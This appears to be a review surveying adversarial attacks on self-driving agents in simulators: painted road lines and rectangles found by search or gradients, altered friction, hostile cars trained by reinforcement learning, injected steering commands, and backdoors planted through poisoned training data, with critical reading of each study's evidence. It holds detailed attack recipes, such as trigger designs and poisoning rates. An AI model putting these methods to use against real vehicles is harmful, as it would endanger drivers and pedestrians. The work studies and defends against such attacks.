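*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) attacks two trained driving networks that came with version 0.8.2 of CARLA. One had learned by reinforcement with A3C, and the other by imitation, copying human drivers in the simulator. Both turn a forward camera image into steering, acceleration and braking. The researchers painted black lines on the road, which a human driver would probably take for tyre marks and ignore.

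A single line has two adjustable values, its position across the road and its rotation. A pair of parallel lines adds the gap between them. The attacker tries the combinations one by one, lets the car drive past each pattern for 60 to 100 frames, and adds up its steering angles:

score = Σₜ θₜ

Positive angles are to the right, so the pattern with the highest score pulls the car furthest right and the one with the lowest score pulls it furthest left. The attacker only needs to run the victim in the simulator many times, without access to its weights or gradients.

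Some patterns made both the A3C network and the imitation network leave their lane, drive off the road or crash. Pairs of lines caused more serious errors than single lines, and right turns were the easiest to attack. The A3C network committed more infractions than the imitation network. Unlike the CarRacing study, these closed-loop tests provide direct evidence that a pattern painted in the scene can mislead an A3C driver.

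The comparison by Boloor and colleagues is weaker evidence that A3C is the more fragile method. It covers only one A3C network and one imitation network, and it shows the infraction rates in charts without giving the numbers. The imitation network also drove better on roads it had not trained on. The researchers chose test drives that both networks completed with few infractions on unmarked roads, but a network that barely manages a turn may need a smaller disturbance to fail.

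The researchers studied the imitation network in more depth because it drove better, so most of their detailed findings apply only to that network. To find out why the lines worked, they traced its strongest internal responses back to the parts of the image that caused them. On an unmarked right turn, the network followed the curve of the double yellow line and steered right, at +0.58. With two black lines on the road, the responses centred on the lines and the network steered left, at −0.18. This resembled its behaviour on an ordinary left turn, where it responded to the kerb and steered at −0.24. The researchers suggest that it mistook the lines for a kerb. This is plausible, but they compared only one frame of each situation, and the A3C network may have failed for another reason.

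### Searching for better lines

Trying every combination becomes slow as patterns grow more complex. If the two lines no longer have to be parallel, the same search needs 12,960 simulated drives. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) estimate that this would take about 45 days for one scenario, although at their figure of 20 to 40 seconds per drive it would take three to six days. They replaced the full search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

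The method fits a statistical model to the patterns already tested. For any untested pattern δ, the model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. The attacker then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y_max:

EI(δ) = (μ − y_max) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y_max) / σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.40. A pattern with a predicted score of 9 and an uncertainty of 3 has one of 0.76, so the attacker tries it first even though its predicted score is lower. Boloor and colleagues ran 400 random drives to fit the model and then 600 guided ones. In all three driving scenarios, this found more successful patterns than either random search or a coarse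 grid of the same length.

The choice of score mattered at least as much as the search method. The sum of steering angles cannot detect a car that swerves and recovers. If the car normally steers at 0 for four frames and the pattern makes it steer at −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the sum is 0, exactly as if there had been no attack. The researchers therefore also tried the distance between the car's path and its normal path, and the total absolute difference in steering:

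score = Σₜ |θₜ − θₜ(clean)|

which is 1.2 in this example. The table gives the percentage of the 600 guided drives in which the imitation network entered the opposite lane, followed by the percentage in which it crashed.

| Score the attacker maximised | Left turn | Straight | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 24.5 / 9.5 |
| Distance from normal path | 35.4 / 0 | 76.2 / 2.5 | 40.2 / 24.0 |
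| Absolute steering difference | 99.8 / 0 | 77.3 / 7.5 | 100 / 95.2 |

On the straight road, searching with the sum of steering angles as the score would have made the network look almost immune, but searching with another score found patterns that pushed it into the opposite lane in three-quarters of the drives. A failed attack may therefore reflect the attacker's choice of objective more than the network's robustness. The percentages don't measure the chance that a randomly painted line would work, because the search keeps returning to patterns similar to those that have already worked.

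The same researchers tried to send the car down a different road without an accident. They first recorded the network's steering angles with the simulator's instruction set to the attacker's route. Then they restored the original instruction and searched for patterns of lines that made the network steer the same way. They counted only trips without any infraction as successes. At a three-way junction, 25.9% of the patterns made a car that should have turned right go straight, and 14.8% made a car that should have gone straight turn right. None made a car that should have gone straight turn left. They did not attack the A3C network in these tests.

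### Painted rectangles and self-correction

*Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving with Fast and Differentiable Image Compositing* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) removed most of the simulated drives from the search. The target was again an imitation-learning network supplied with CARLA, so the results do not directly measure a reinforcement-learning agent, but the method works with any driving network whose gradients the attacker can compute.

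The attacker records the camera frames from a drive on the clean road and edits the pattern into them afterwards. For each frame, they estimate a homography, which maps points on the flat road to points in the image, and a colour correction, because the same paint looks different in the camera image. With a single rectangle, the new value of pixel n is

I(n) = (1 − V) · I_clean(n) + V · (C · x + b)

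where V is 1 if the rectangle covers the pixel and 0 if not, with values in between at the edges. The paint colour is x, and C and b convert it to the colour the camera would record. Every step from the paint to the steering angle then has a gradient, or an approximation of one. Each rectangle has seven adjustable values, four for its shape and position and three for its colour.

A car that reacts to the pattern will no longer follow the path of a recorded drive. To address this, Yang and colleagues use three recordings: one normal drive, one with random nudges to the left and one with random nudges to the right. They optimise one pattern on the normal and left-hand drives to make the car steer left, and another on the normal and right-hand drives to make it steer right, then keep whichever changes the steering more. The pattern therefore has to keep working after the car has begun to drift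 in the intended direction, when the network would normally correct the drift.

They measured harm with the penalty points of the CARLA driving challenge, which gives 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. With five rectangles, patterns based on the normal drive alone scored 4.17 on average, and adding the two nudged drives raised this to 6.65. The car's average deviation from its path rose much less, from 1.23 to 1.33, so preparing for self-correction seems to have made the deviations more dangerous but not much larger. Using more than three drives gave no further benefit with five rectangles.

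The method needs 61 simulator runs for each scenario: 36 to estimate the homographies, 22 for the colours and 3 to record the clean frames. Bayesian optimisation needs 1,000. The total time fell from 7–25 hours to at most 2.5 hours. The next table compares the average penalties over 40 scenarios, each with ten runs in random traffic.

| Correct behaviour | Bayesian, one black rectangle | Gradient, one black rectangle | Bayesian, five coloured | Gradient, five coloured |
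|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.24 | 2.33 | 1.69 | 4.86 |
| Left | 4.70 | 4.15 | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| Right | 5.14 | 6.90 | 7.92 | 9.04 |

With one black rectangle, the gradient method and the Bayesian search performed about equally except on roads to the right. Gradients had the clearest advantage with five rectangles on straight roads, where the Bayesian search had to optimize 35 values and did worse than it had with one rectangle. Driving straight looked safe in the earlier work partly because the search was too weak to find the patterns that make it fail.

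These penalties have no baseline for the unpainted road with traffic, so random cars and pedestrians could have caused some of the points, even though the network drove every scenario without infractions on the clean road. In tests without traffic, the five-rectangle patterns averaged 3.00 on straight roads, 4.17 on left turns and 7.00 on right turns, so the paint alone caused many errors. The researchers optimised the patterns for a clear noon, and with traffic the average penalty fell from 6.65 to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. The sunset penalty was still about two-thirds of the noon one, which makes the patterns a greater threat than if they worked in only one kind of light.

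An attacker could adapt the method to an A3C or DDQN driver by replacing the steering difference with the losses that digital attacks use against those agents. If the agent uses stacked frames, the attacker would edit the pattern into each frame at the position where it would have appeared when that frame was recorded. None of the studies in this section attacks a DDQN, so how vulnerable it is to painted patterns can only be guessed from the digital attacks.

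### Friction and bumps in TORCS

An attacker could also change how the car responds to its controls without altering the image. On a slippery road, a network may identify the corner correctly and output the steering it learned in training, but the car no longer turns as sharply. Pan, Xiao and colleagues tested this in TORCS with the plain DQN driver from their work on query-based attacks. Their attacker could change ten values that describe the road's friction and bumps, each by up to 10%.

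The attacker's goal was to bring the car to a chosen bad state after a set number of steps. Since the simulator gives no gradient for friction, the researchers trained a second agent with DDPG to adjust the road. Its reward was

r = 1 / ‖s − s_target‖

where s is the state the car actually reached. They compared this agent with a random search under the same 10% limit.

The trained attacker brought the car to within 22.75 of the target state, only 9% closer than random search (25.02). In Hopper, a simulated robot task where the attacker altered the robot's body mass and inertia, the distance fell from 1.89 to 0.0017. The paper gives no distance for the unmodified road, so the TORCS figures do not show how much either method changed the car's path. They also do not show how often it crashed. Pan, Xiao and colleagues judge from example images that the car ended up in a state similar to the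 target, which is generous given the remaining distance of 22.75.

The form of the reward may have held the attacker back. The reward rises only from 0.040 at a distance of 25.02 to 0.044 at 22.75, and it stays small until the attacker is already close to the target. The 10% limit matters too, because a 10% cut in friction only slightly lowers the highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend. That speed is √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and R is the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, cutting μ from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers it from 22.1 to 21.0 metres per second, so only a car already within about 5% of its limit would slide. Oil or ice would reduce friction far more, but the experiment did not test changes of that size.

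## Hostile cars and altered control commands

An attacker can make the victim crash without altering its camera, its software or the road. The attacker can drive another car to create a situation that the victim sees accurately but handles badly, or change the victim's correct steering command before it reaches the wheels.

### Training a car to make another car fail

The method for training a hostile car comes from contests between simulated robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe a game in which two agents share an environment, and the next state depends on what both of them do. If both keep learning, each faces an opponent that changes all the time. Once the victim's weights stop changing, its reactions become part of the environment:

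T_adv(s, a_adv) = T(s, a_adv, a_vic), with a_vic drawn from π_vic(· | s)

Here T gives the probability of each next state. The attacker now has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which PPO or a similar algorithm can solve without the victim's weights. But the attacker needs either a copy of the victim to train against or a lot of time interacting with the victim itself.

In one contest, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%, even though it only lay on the ground in contorted poses. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in the way. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

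A hostile car can defeat the victim by confusing its network or by ramming it. A crash caused by ramming is weak evidence of a flaw in the network, because even a perfect driver might not escape. This is partly why Gleave and colleagues chose contests instead of driving. Driving depends on cooperation, so other drivers may be able to exploit even the best possible policy.

### Crashes that the victim could have avoided

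In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden make a similar objection to a hostile car trained by Behzadan and Munir. That car raced up to the victim from behind, so the crash was very hard to avoid and would have been the attacker's fault.

Kuutti and colleagues put their attacker in front instead. On a straight highway, the victim follows the hostile car and tries to keep a headway of two seconds, where headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed. The attacker, an A2C agent, controls only the lead car's acceleration, between −6 and 2 metres per second squared, and must keep to a set range of speeds. At each step it earns

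r = min(1/h, 100)

where h is the headway in seconds. The reward is 0.5 at the intended headway and 10 at a tenth of a second.

These limits leave a competent follower plenty of room. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, and the lead car brakes as hard as it can to 17 metres per second. A follower that brakes equally hard but starts a second later loses only 13 metres of the gap. A follower that crashes has probably made its own mistake, such as closing in too fast beforehand.

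The researchers attacked two published car-following networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Both take a few numbers as input, such as speed and headway, rather than camera images. In 50,000 episodes against each, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning network 16 times. Neither had crashed in ten hours of hand-designed tests. The imitation network had looked safer in those tests because its minimum headway was 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the other network.

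The imitation network accelerated whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was braking and already much slower. One attacker exploited this flaw by speeding up and slowing down until the follower was approaching fast, then braking hard. Another slowed both cars to a low speed, pulled away, and braked when the follower accelerated to catch up. Each training run tended to settle on a single strategy, so a tester needs several runs to find several flaws.

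The 16 crashes probably understate the other network's weakness. They occurred only when the lead car could reach 35 metres per second, above the 30 that the follower had met in training. In one of the two settings that allowed this speed, the first crash came after an average of 2,451 of 2,500 episodes, so the attacker had barely begun to succeed when training ended. Both totals also include early episodes in which the attacker had learned little, so neither gives the crash rate for a fully trained attacker. Kuutti and colleagues took the follower from the same earlier A2C work that they drew on to train their attacker, so the result applies to an A2C driver but not to A3C, a close relative.

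### A3C as victim and as attacker

Sharif and Marijan compared seven algorithms in CARLA. The drivers with discrete actions used A3C, A2C, PPO, DQN and IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which separate actors gather experience for a central learner. Those with continuous controls used DDPG and TD3. The researchers trained the cars together at a four-way intersection and also tested them at a T-junction not used in training.

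A3C was the best of the discrete drivers. At the four-way intersection, among the other learning cars, it hit no vehicles and never left the road. A2C and IMPALA had equally clean records, but only because they stood still. Sharif and Marijan therefore chose A3C and TD3 as victims, froze their weights, and trained hostile cars against them with all the algorithms. Apart from a constant, a hostile car's reward at each step was

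r = progress + speed/10 + 5 · (collision) + 0.05 · (off the road)

where the terms in brackets are 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The next table gives the A3C victim's error rates at the four-way intersection, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Hostile car's algorithm | Collision with vehicles | Collision with objects | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| A2C | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
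| A3C | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| IMPALA | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| DQN | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The researchers calculate the rate by averaging the error percentages of individual episodes, so one long collision can count for more than several brief ones. A rate of 0.35 therefore does not mean that 35% of the episodes ended in a crash.

The PPO car was by far the most dangerous at this intersection, and the A3C car was the only other one that caused collisions with vehicles. At the T-junction, the PPO and A3C cars caused no vehicle collisions, while the IMPALA car caused them at a rate of 0.15. The hostile cars had not trained at the T-junction, and the study compares only one trained car per algorithm, so an algorithm's rank may reflect the road or a lucky training run. The firmer result is that an A3C driver with no vehicle collisions among ordinary learning cars had many when one hostile car joined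 it.

The comparison does not include DDQN. It also has no results for plain DQN under attack, because the DQN car drove too badly to be chosen as a victim.

### Retraining the victims

Training alongside a hostile car might remove the weaknesses it exposes. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) tests this with PPO agents only. Two victims drove straight across a T-junction in CARLA while a hostile car was supposed to turn left. The researchers trained the hostile car against one victim and then tested it against both.

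Two rewards were tried for the hostile car. One was much the same as in the seven-algorithm comparison, and the other left out the collision term and had terms only for progress, speed and driving off the road. Each cell in the table gives the error rate for the first victim, then the second.

| Situation | Collision with vehicles | Collision with objects | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile car | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.28 |
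| Hostile car rewarded for collisions | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.38 |
| The same, after retraining | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.21 |
| Hostile car with no collision reward | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| The same, after retraining | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.17 |

The car with no reward for collisions did more damage than the one that sought them. Sharif and Marijan conclude that its odd driving created misleading observations for the victims. They may be right, but this car's reward doesn't depend on the victims. Any speed above 0.5 on the simulator's scale also earns more than driving off the road does, so the reward mostly encourages fast, careless driving. The study has no comparison like the random or hidden opponents of Gleave and colleagues, so it cannot show whether the car confused the victims' networks or simply blocked the road. Early stopping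 may also have kept some of the collision-seeking car's error rates low, since Sharif and Marijan say it limited the object collisions they could detect.

Retraining against the collision-seeking car made the victims collide with vehicles more often. The researchers' explanation is that the victims mostly had no way to escape the deliberate crashes, so they could not learn to avoid them. This is a practical reason to limit the attacker, as Kuutti and colleagues did, because an attacker that only causes unavoidable crashes is of little use for testing or training.

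Retraining the victim agents against the hostile car sharply reduced every error rate, but their first collision still came after about 15 seconds, almost exactly as before. The error rates fell in the simulator because the agents got better at recovering and driving on after a collision, but passengers in a real car would already have had an accident.

Some of the improvement may also come from the additional training itself. The original victims trained for about 300,000 steps, and retraining added 134,000. Afterwards, the second victim was off the road less often with the hostile car present (0.17) than it had originally been without one (0.28). A control group with the same extra training and no hostile car would show how much the attacker contributed. Sharif and Marijan also test the retrained cars only against the hostile car used in retraining. In the robot contests, Gleave and colleagues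 found that fine-tuning protected a victim against one opponent, but that the same attack method then produced a new opponent that beat it.

### Two Double DQN cars on one road

Direct evidence on DDQN driving comes from Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*. In their CARLA experiment, both the victim and the hostile car are dueling Double DQN agents. A dueling network splits its estimate into the value of the situation and the advantage of each action:

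Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A(s, ·)

Each agent still outputs one value per action, and it trains with the Double DQN target and prioritised replay. It receives four forward-facing frames in which the simulator has labelled the objects, plus the car's motion and last commands. Each of its nine actions combines a throttle change (up, down or none) with a steering change (left, right or none), in steps of 0.2.

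The victim must drive a 1.4-kilometre route without a collision. The hostile car starts ahead of the victim, facing it. It earns points for speed, for approaching the victim and above all for hitting it, and loses points for hitting anything else. Further reward terms discourage it from oversteering or straying far from the route. Without these terms, it learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the way, which caused many crashes but gave the victim little variety to learn from.

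Gupta and colleagues first trained a baseline car alone on the route, then started both agents from copies of it. The table compares the baseline with the victim after 243,000 and 353,000 episodes, with 100 trials in each setting. Percentages with a plus sign are changes from the baseline.

| Test | Baseline | 243,000 episodes | 353,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 moving cars: covered 95% of route | 23% | 49% | 61% |
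| 50 moving cars: time to failure | – | +38.0% | +44.9% |
| 50 moving cars: distance | – | +29.6% | +41.8% |
| 5 parked cars: covered 95% of route | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 parked cars: time to failure | – | +37.0% | +63.0% |
| 5 parked cars: distance | – | +31.9% | +64.1% |
| Hostile car: hit the victim | 22% | 34% | 28% |

Training with the hostile car clearly improved driving in traffic and around obstacles, and did not worsen it on an empty road, where every version finished the route. Collisions in traffic were also 45% to 66% less intense. Time to failure is a slightly awkward measure because a successful run is scored by its completion time, so a car that finished more slowly would appear to survive longer. The distance and completion figures do not have this problem, and they also show an improvement.

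However, the baseline had never encountered another car in training, while the car it was compared with had trained with one for hundreds of thousands of episodes. A car trained in ordinary traffic might have learned the same things, but the study does not test this.

Against the hostile car, the retrained victims did no better than the baseline. Their hit rates were higher, but with 100 trials each, chance could easily explain a gap of six points and might explain one of twelve. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hostile car had learned to attack these particular victims, and they expect the trained driver to be better off on ordinary roads, where collisions are rarely deliberate. The last row of the table matters most for security because it shows that a DDQN driver can become much better at avoiding accidents without becoming any harder to attack.

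### Changing the steering after the network has chosen

Tampering with the control commands bypasses the driving network's perception. *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, considers an attacker who has gained access to the car's internal message network or who uses electromagnetic interference to induce false signals in the steering cable. The attacker can add to the steering adjustment but cannot alter the throttle or brakes.

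The victim car drives along a simulated freeway in CARLA at 16 metres per second and overtakes six cars travelling at 6 metres per second. One of two drivers controls it. The end-to-end driver is a SAC agent that turns labelled camera images directly into controls. The modular driver is CARLA's autopilot, which plans a path and uses a feedback controller to measure how far the car has strayed from it and steer back.

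Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, extend the experiment and give the steering rule in full:

steerₜ = 0.1 · (uₜ + δₜ) + 0.9 · steerₜ₋₁, with |δₜ| ≤ ε

Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), uₜ is the adjustment the driver requests, also between −1 and 1, and δₜ is the attacker's addition. Here the attack budget ε limits the change to the command rather than to pixels. With a budget of 1, the attacker can shift the steering by at most 0.1 in one step of a tenth of a second. But 90% of each shift carries over to the next step, so if the driver did not react, a constant attack at full budget would move the steering by 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, within a second.

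The driver reacts and can request an adjustment in the opposite direction. On a straight road, an immediate and complete response would cancel an attack with a budget of up to 1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly and firmly the driver corrects unintended drift.

The attacker is another SAC network. Because it may not be able to read the victim's sensors, it has its own, either a camera on the roof or a hidden motion sensor. Its reward has three parts:

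- It gains a fixed amount for a side collision and loses the same amount for any other kind.
- While the victim is roughly alongside another car, it earns more the more directly the victim heads towards that car.
- At all other times, it pays a penalty equal to the size of its perturbation.

The attacker learns to wait for an overtaking manoeuvre. The motion sensor does not show where the other cars are, so the researchers trained the attacker that uses it to imitate the one that uses a camera.

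At a budget of 1, the camera-based attack cut the end-to-end driver's reward by 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28, and nearly always caused a side collision with the first car the driver met. The motion-sensor attack was somewhat less effective and less consistent. For both attacks, most of the change came between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75, which suggests that the driver tolerates small disturbances but fails abruptly when they get larger.

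Wu and colleagues tested both drivers at budgets from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with ten drives at each. Side collisions became the usual outcome once the average perturbation exceeded about 0.5 for the end-to-end driver and 0.6 for the modular one. Successful attacks took an average of 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end driver and 1.14 seconds against the modular one. Both times are shorter than the 1.25 seconds that the researchers cite as the fastest human reaction in complex traffic, so a person behind the wheel would probably not have time to take over.

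The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 are not safe limits, because Wu and colleagues count only side collisions as successes. A car that swerved into the roadside barrier counts as a failed attack. The small gap between the two thresholds is also weak evidence of a real difference, since each budget was tested in ten drives on one stretch of freeway.

The first study concludes that the modular driver is more resilient than the end-to-end driver. In the 2025 extension, however, the modular driver copes well with weak attacks but becomes highly vulnerable to strong ones. The end-to-end driver withstands strong attacks better, but it follows its path less precisely even without an attack. The extension adds a third driver, a learned policy that receives eight numbers, including the deviation from the path, instead of images. Like the modular driver, it stays stable under weak attacks but fails sharply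 beyond a threshold. These results may not carry over to modular systems in real cars, because a simulator's autopilot is much simpler.

Retraining the end-to-end driver under attack made it more resistant, but it drove worse when there was no attack. Changing the mix of attacked and normal episodes reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers then used a progressive neural network, which keeps the original driver intact and adds a second set of layers for attacks. This preserved normal driving and worked better under attack than plain retraining, but still required knowledge of the attacker's strategy. Their later design keeps the modular driver and adds a learned correction that switches on only when the car's motion no longer fits a simple model of how it should respond to its controls. This reduced deviation from the path under attack by up to 78%.

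None of these attacked agents uses DDQN or A3C. The attack would work on either, because it acts after the network selects an action, but their ability to recover could differ. A DDQN with a few steering levels can correct only in fixed steps, which may be too coarse to cancel a small perturbation and too weak to cancel a large one.

### A Q-learning driver that withstood sensor noise

*Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a poster by He and Mori at the 2024 VehicleSec symposium, tested both kinds of interference on one driver, with sharply different results. The driver uses simple Q-learning in TORCS and has five steering values: −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The attack is active whenever the car is turning and has already drifted towards the inside of the turn.

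The researchers first shifted the agent's readings of its angle and its position on the track by 0.1 or 0.3, in the direction most likely to cause a crash. These attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers then left the readings unchanged and replaced each steering value the agent chose with a neighbouring value. In 50 runs of 30 seconds each, this second attack succeeded about 60% of the time with a strict trigger and 78% with a trigger that fired more often.

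He and Mori attribute the driver's resistance to its coarse steering, because a small change in a reading may not be enough to select a different steering value. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the DQN agents that fell to FGSM also had just a few actions. Here, though, the attacker shifted only two readings, by a fixed amount and without using gradients. If the driver looks up its action values in a table, as simple Q-learning usually does, it also takes the same action for all readings within a cell, whereas a deep network has no such cells.

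The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven. The action attack changes the steering command every time it runs, and moving from a value of 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the steering by five. The sensor attack has an effect only if it changes the driver's choice. The poster is good evidence that a driver can be robust to one kind of interference and fragile to another, but it provides little evidence of how a DQN or DDQN would respond to altered sensor readings. Testing that would require a deep network with the same five steering values, perturbations computed from its gradients, and a count of how often each attack changed the steering.

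## Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network. The car drives normally until a trigger appears, such as a patch in the camera image or a particular manoeuvre by a nearby car. It then carries out the hidden response, such as accelerating towards the car in front. The attacker creates this weakness and chooses its trigger, whereas run-time perturbations rely on weaknesses the network already has.

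### How tampered training creates a backdoor

An agent learns from observations, actions and rewards, and an attacker may be able to alter all three. Attackers usually add the trigger to a small share of the training observations and give a high reward when the agent responds with a chosen target action. The learning algorithm treats this reward like any other, so a DQN or DDQN learns a higher value for the target action when an observation contains the trigger.

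An actor-critic agent learns from the advantage, so the attacker also has to make the other actions look worse. Ignoring later rewards, if every action earned +1 when the trigger was present, the critic would come to expect +1, the advantage would fall to zero, and the actor would learn nothing. If instead the target action earns +1, the others earn −1, and the agent picks the target action half the time, the critic expects 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

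Ordinary test drives miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger, and the agent's other behaviour barely changes. Searching for the trigger is slow. Even a tester who knew it was a 3 × 3 patch of one grey shade in an 84 × 84 image would have 6,724 positions and 256 shades to try, or about 1.7 million combinations.

### A small patch in Atari games

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted such a patch in the top left corner of the newest frame. Their agents played six Atari games and learned with parallel advantage actor-critic, a method closely related to A3C.

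The researchers considered two attackers. The stronger one, such as a company hired to train the agent, can change observations, actions and rewards. It forces the target action in half of the altered observations and a different action in the other half. The weaker one, such as the maker of a tampered simulator, cannot change actions, so it rewards or punishes the actions the agent chooses.

Altering 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%, was enough to plant these backdoors. When the patch was present, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. A third type of backdoor, which makes the agent act at random, needed more altered observations. The table shows the average number of steps before agents lost a life in Breakout.

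| Breakout agent | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 613 | 723 |
| Target action, stronger attacker | 660 | 24 |
| Target action, weaker attacker | 621 | 26 |
| Random actions | 741 | 20 |

About 20 steps pass between hits, so the backdoored agents typically missed the ball almost at once. The patch did not harm the normally trained agent, which confirms that the tampering caused the failures. The weaker attacker did nearly as well as the stronger one, so a developer who trains an agent in-house but downloads the simulator is also at risk.

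In these tests the patch stayed on screen until the agent lost a life. To do the same to a car, an attacker would need to access the camera feed or put a sticker on the lens, because a mark on the road would not stay in one corner of the image.

### Traffic waves and a staged crash

The trigger can also be the motion of another car, which the victim detects through its own sensors. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) tested this on a DDPG controller for congested traffic in SUMO. On a 230-metre circular track with 21 vehicles, simulated human drivers produce waves of braking and accelerating. A single automated car learns to smooth them out by adjusting its speed.

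The attacker starts with the trained controller and records its responses to 80,000 genuine situations. They then add 800 trigger situations, label each with a harmful acceleration, and retrain the network on the mixture. This attack changes observations and actions but not rewards. Trigger samples make up about 1% of the data, 40 times their share in the Atari experiment, even though that experiment used 25 times as many.

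One trigger makes the car crash into the vehicle ahead, so that the driver in front can claim on the victim's insurance. The trigger occurs when the victim is travelling at about 4.0 metres per second, the car ahead is travelling at about 2.0, and the gap is about 2.4 metres. In one test, the gap was 2.17 metres and the victim was closing it at 1.76 metres per second. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared, and the cars collided about a second later. In the same situation, the original controller braked at 2.98 metres per second squared. If the car ahead held its speed, the gap would have shrunk by only about half a metre.

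The crash attack succeeded in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions and in a demonstration on a two-lane track. The collisions were low-speed, with a speed difference of roughly 9 kilometres per hour in the example, so they suit insurance fraud better than an attempt to injure someone.

The other attack brings back the congestion the controller is supposed to remove. When the trigger appeared, the victim braked at 2.1 metres per second squared, whereas the original controller would have accelerated gently. Five seconds later, a second trigger made it accelerate. Waves returned within about 20 seconds, and some cars came to a complete stop.

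Without a trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original, over three 400-second runs, or 20 minutes of driving in total. Longer tests might set off the backdoor by accident, because a car in a traffic jam can easily close in on a slower one at a short distance. *Stop-and-Go* uses triggers that resemble genuine data, to hide them from statistical checks, but this also makes them more likely to occur by chance.

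### Triggers spread over time

A trigger made of several manoeuvres in a set order is less likely to occur by chance than a single manoeuvre. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, built such triggers in a modified version of highway-env. In one of them, the attacker's car starts 30 to 60 metres ahead of the victim in the lane to its right. It moves into the victim's lane and accelerates to 25 metres per second, holds that speed for one time step, then moves back and slows to 20.

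The attacker controls the training and allows a malicious car to appear in 30% of episodes. When that car completes the sequence, a different reward applies for a limited number of steps:

r = 2.5 · (collision) + 0.4 · (60 − d) / 60

The collision term is 1 if the victim crashes and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance to the car in front, capped at 60 metres. The normal reward deducts 1.2 for a crash, so the trigger turns a penalty of 1.2 into a gain of 2.5.

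The attacked agents were three variants of DQN, all trained with the plain DQN target. One had a recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier observations. Another had an attention layer, which gives more weight to the nearby cars that matter most. The third, Yu and Liu's network, had both. The table shows how often each agent crashed within a set time after the trigger.

| Scenario | Recurrent | Attention | Both |
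|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 39% | 4% | 100% |
| Highway, second trigger | 33% | 5% | 100% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 79% | 31% | 98.5% |

The network with both layers drove best and was the easiest to attack. Its average reward without the trigger changed by at most 3.1%. The attention-only network had low crash rates because it could not remember the earlier manoeuvres. A DQN or DDQN that receives four stacked frames might learn a trigger that fits within those frames, but *Don't Watch Me* does not test this.

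Some of the crashes may have had causes other than the backdoor. The recurrent network crashed in 54% of roundabout episodes even without a trigger, so its 79% crash rate with the trigger overstates the backdoor's effect. On the two-way road, the trigger includes sudden braking by a car two places ahead of the victim, which is dangerous for any driver. Yu and Liu do not report how often a normally trained agent crashes after the same manoeuvres. Wang and colleagues did test their original controller against their trigger, and it avoided the collision.

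### Poisoning a set of recorded drives

An attacker who cannot control the training may still be able to tamper with the training data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of from their own driving. Developers often pay outside companies to label such recordings, and a dishonest labeller could alter them without knowing which algorithm the developer will use.

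In the MetaDrive simulator, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training data. One trigger was two cars passing the agent's car at the same time, one on each side, which was meant to make the agent suddenly turn left. They tested it mainly on COptiDICE, an offline method that performs well in MetaDrive. On the easiest roads, the poisoned agent scored 368 without the trigger, compared with 388 for a clean agent, and always reached its destination. With the trigger, it scored 8 and never reached its destination.

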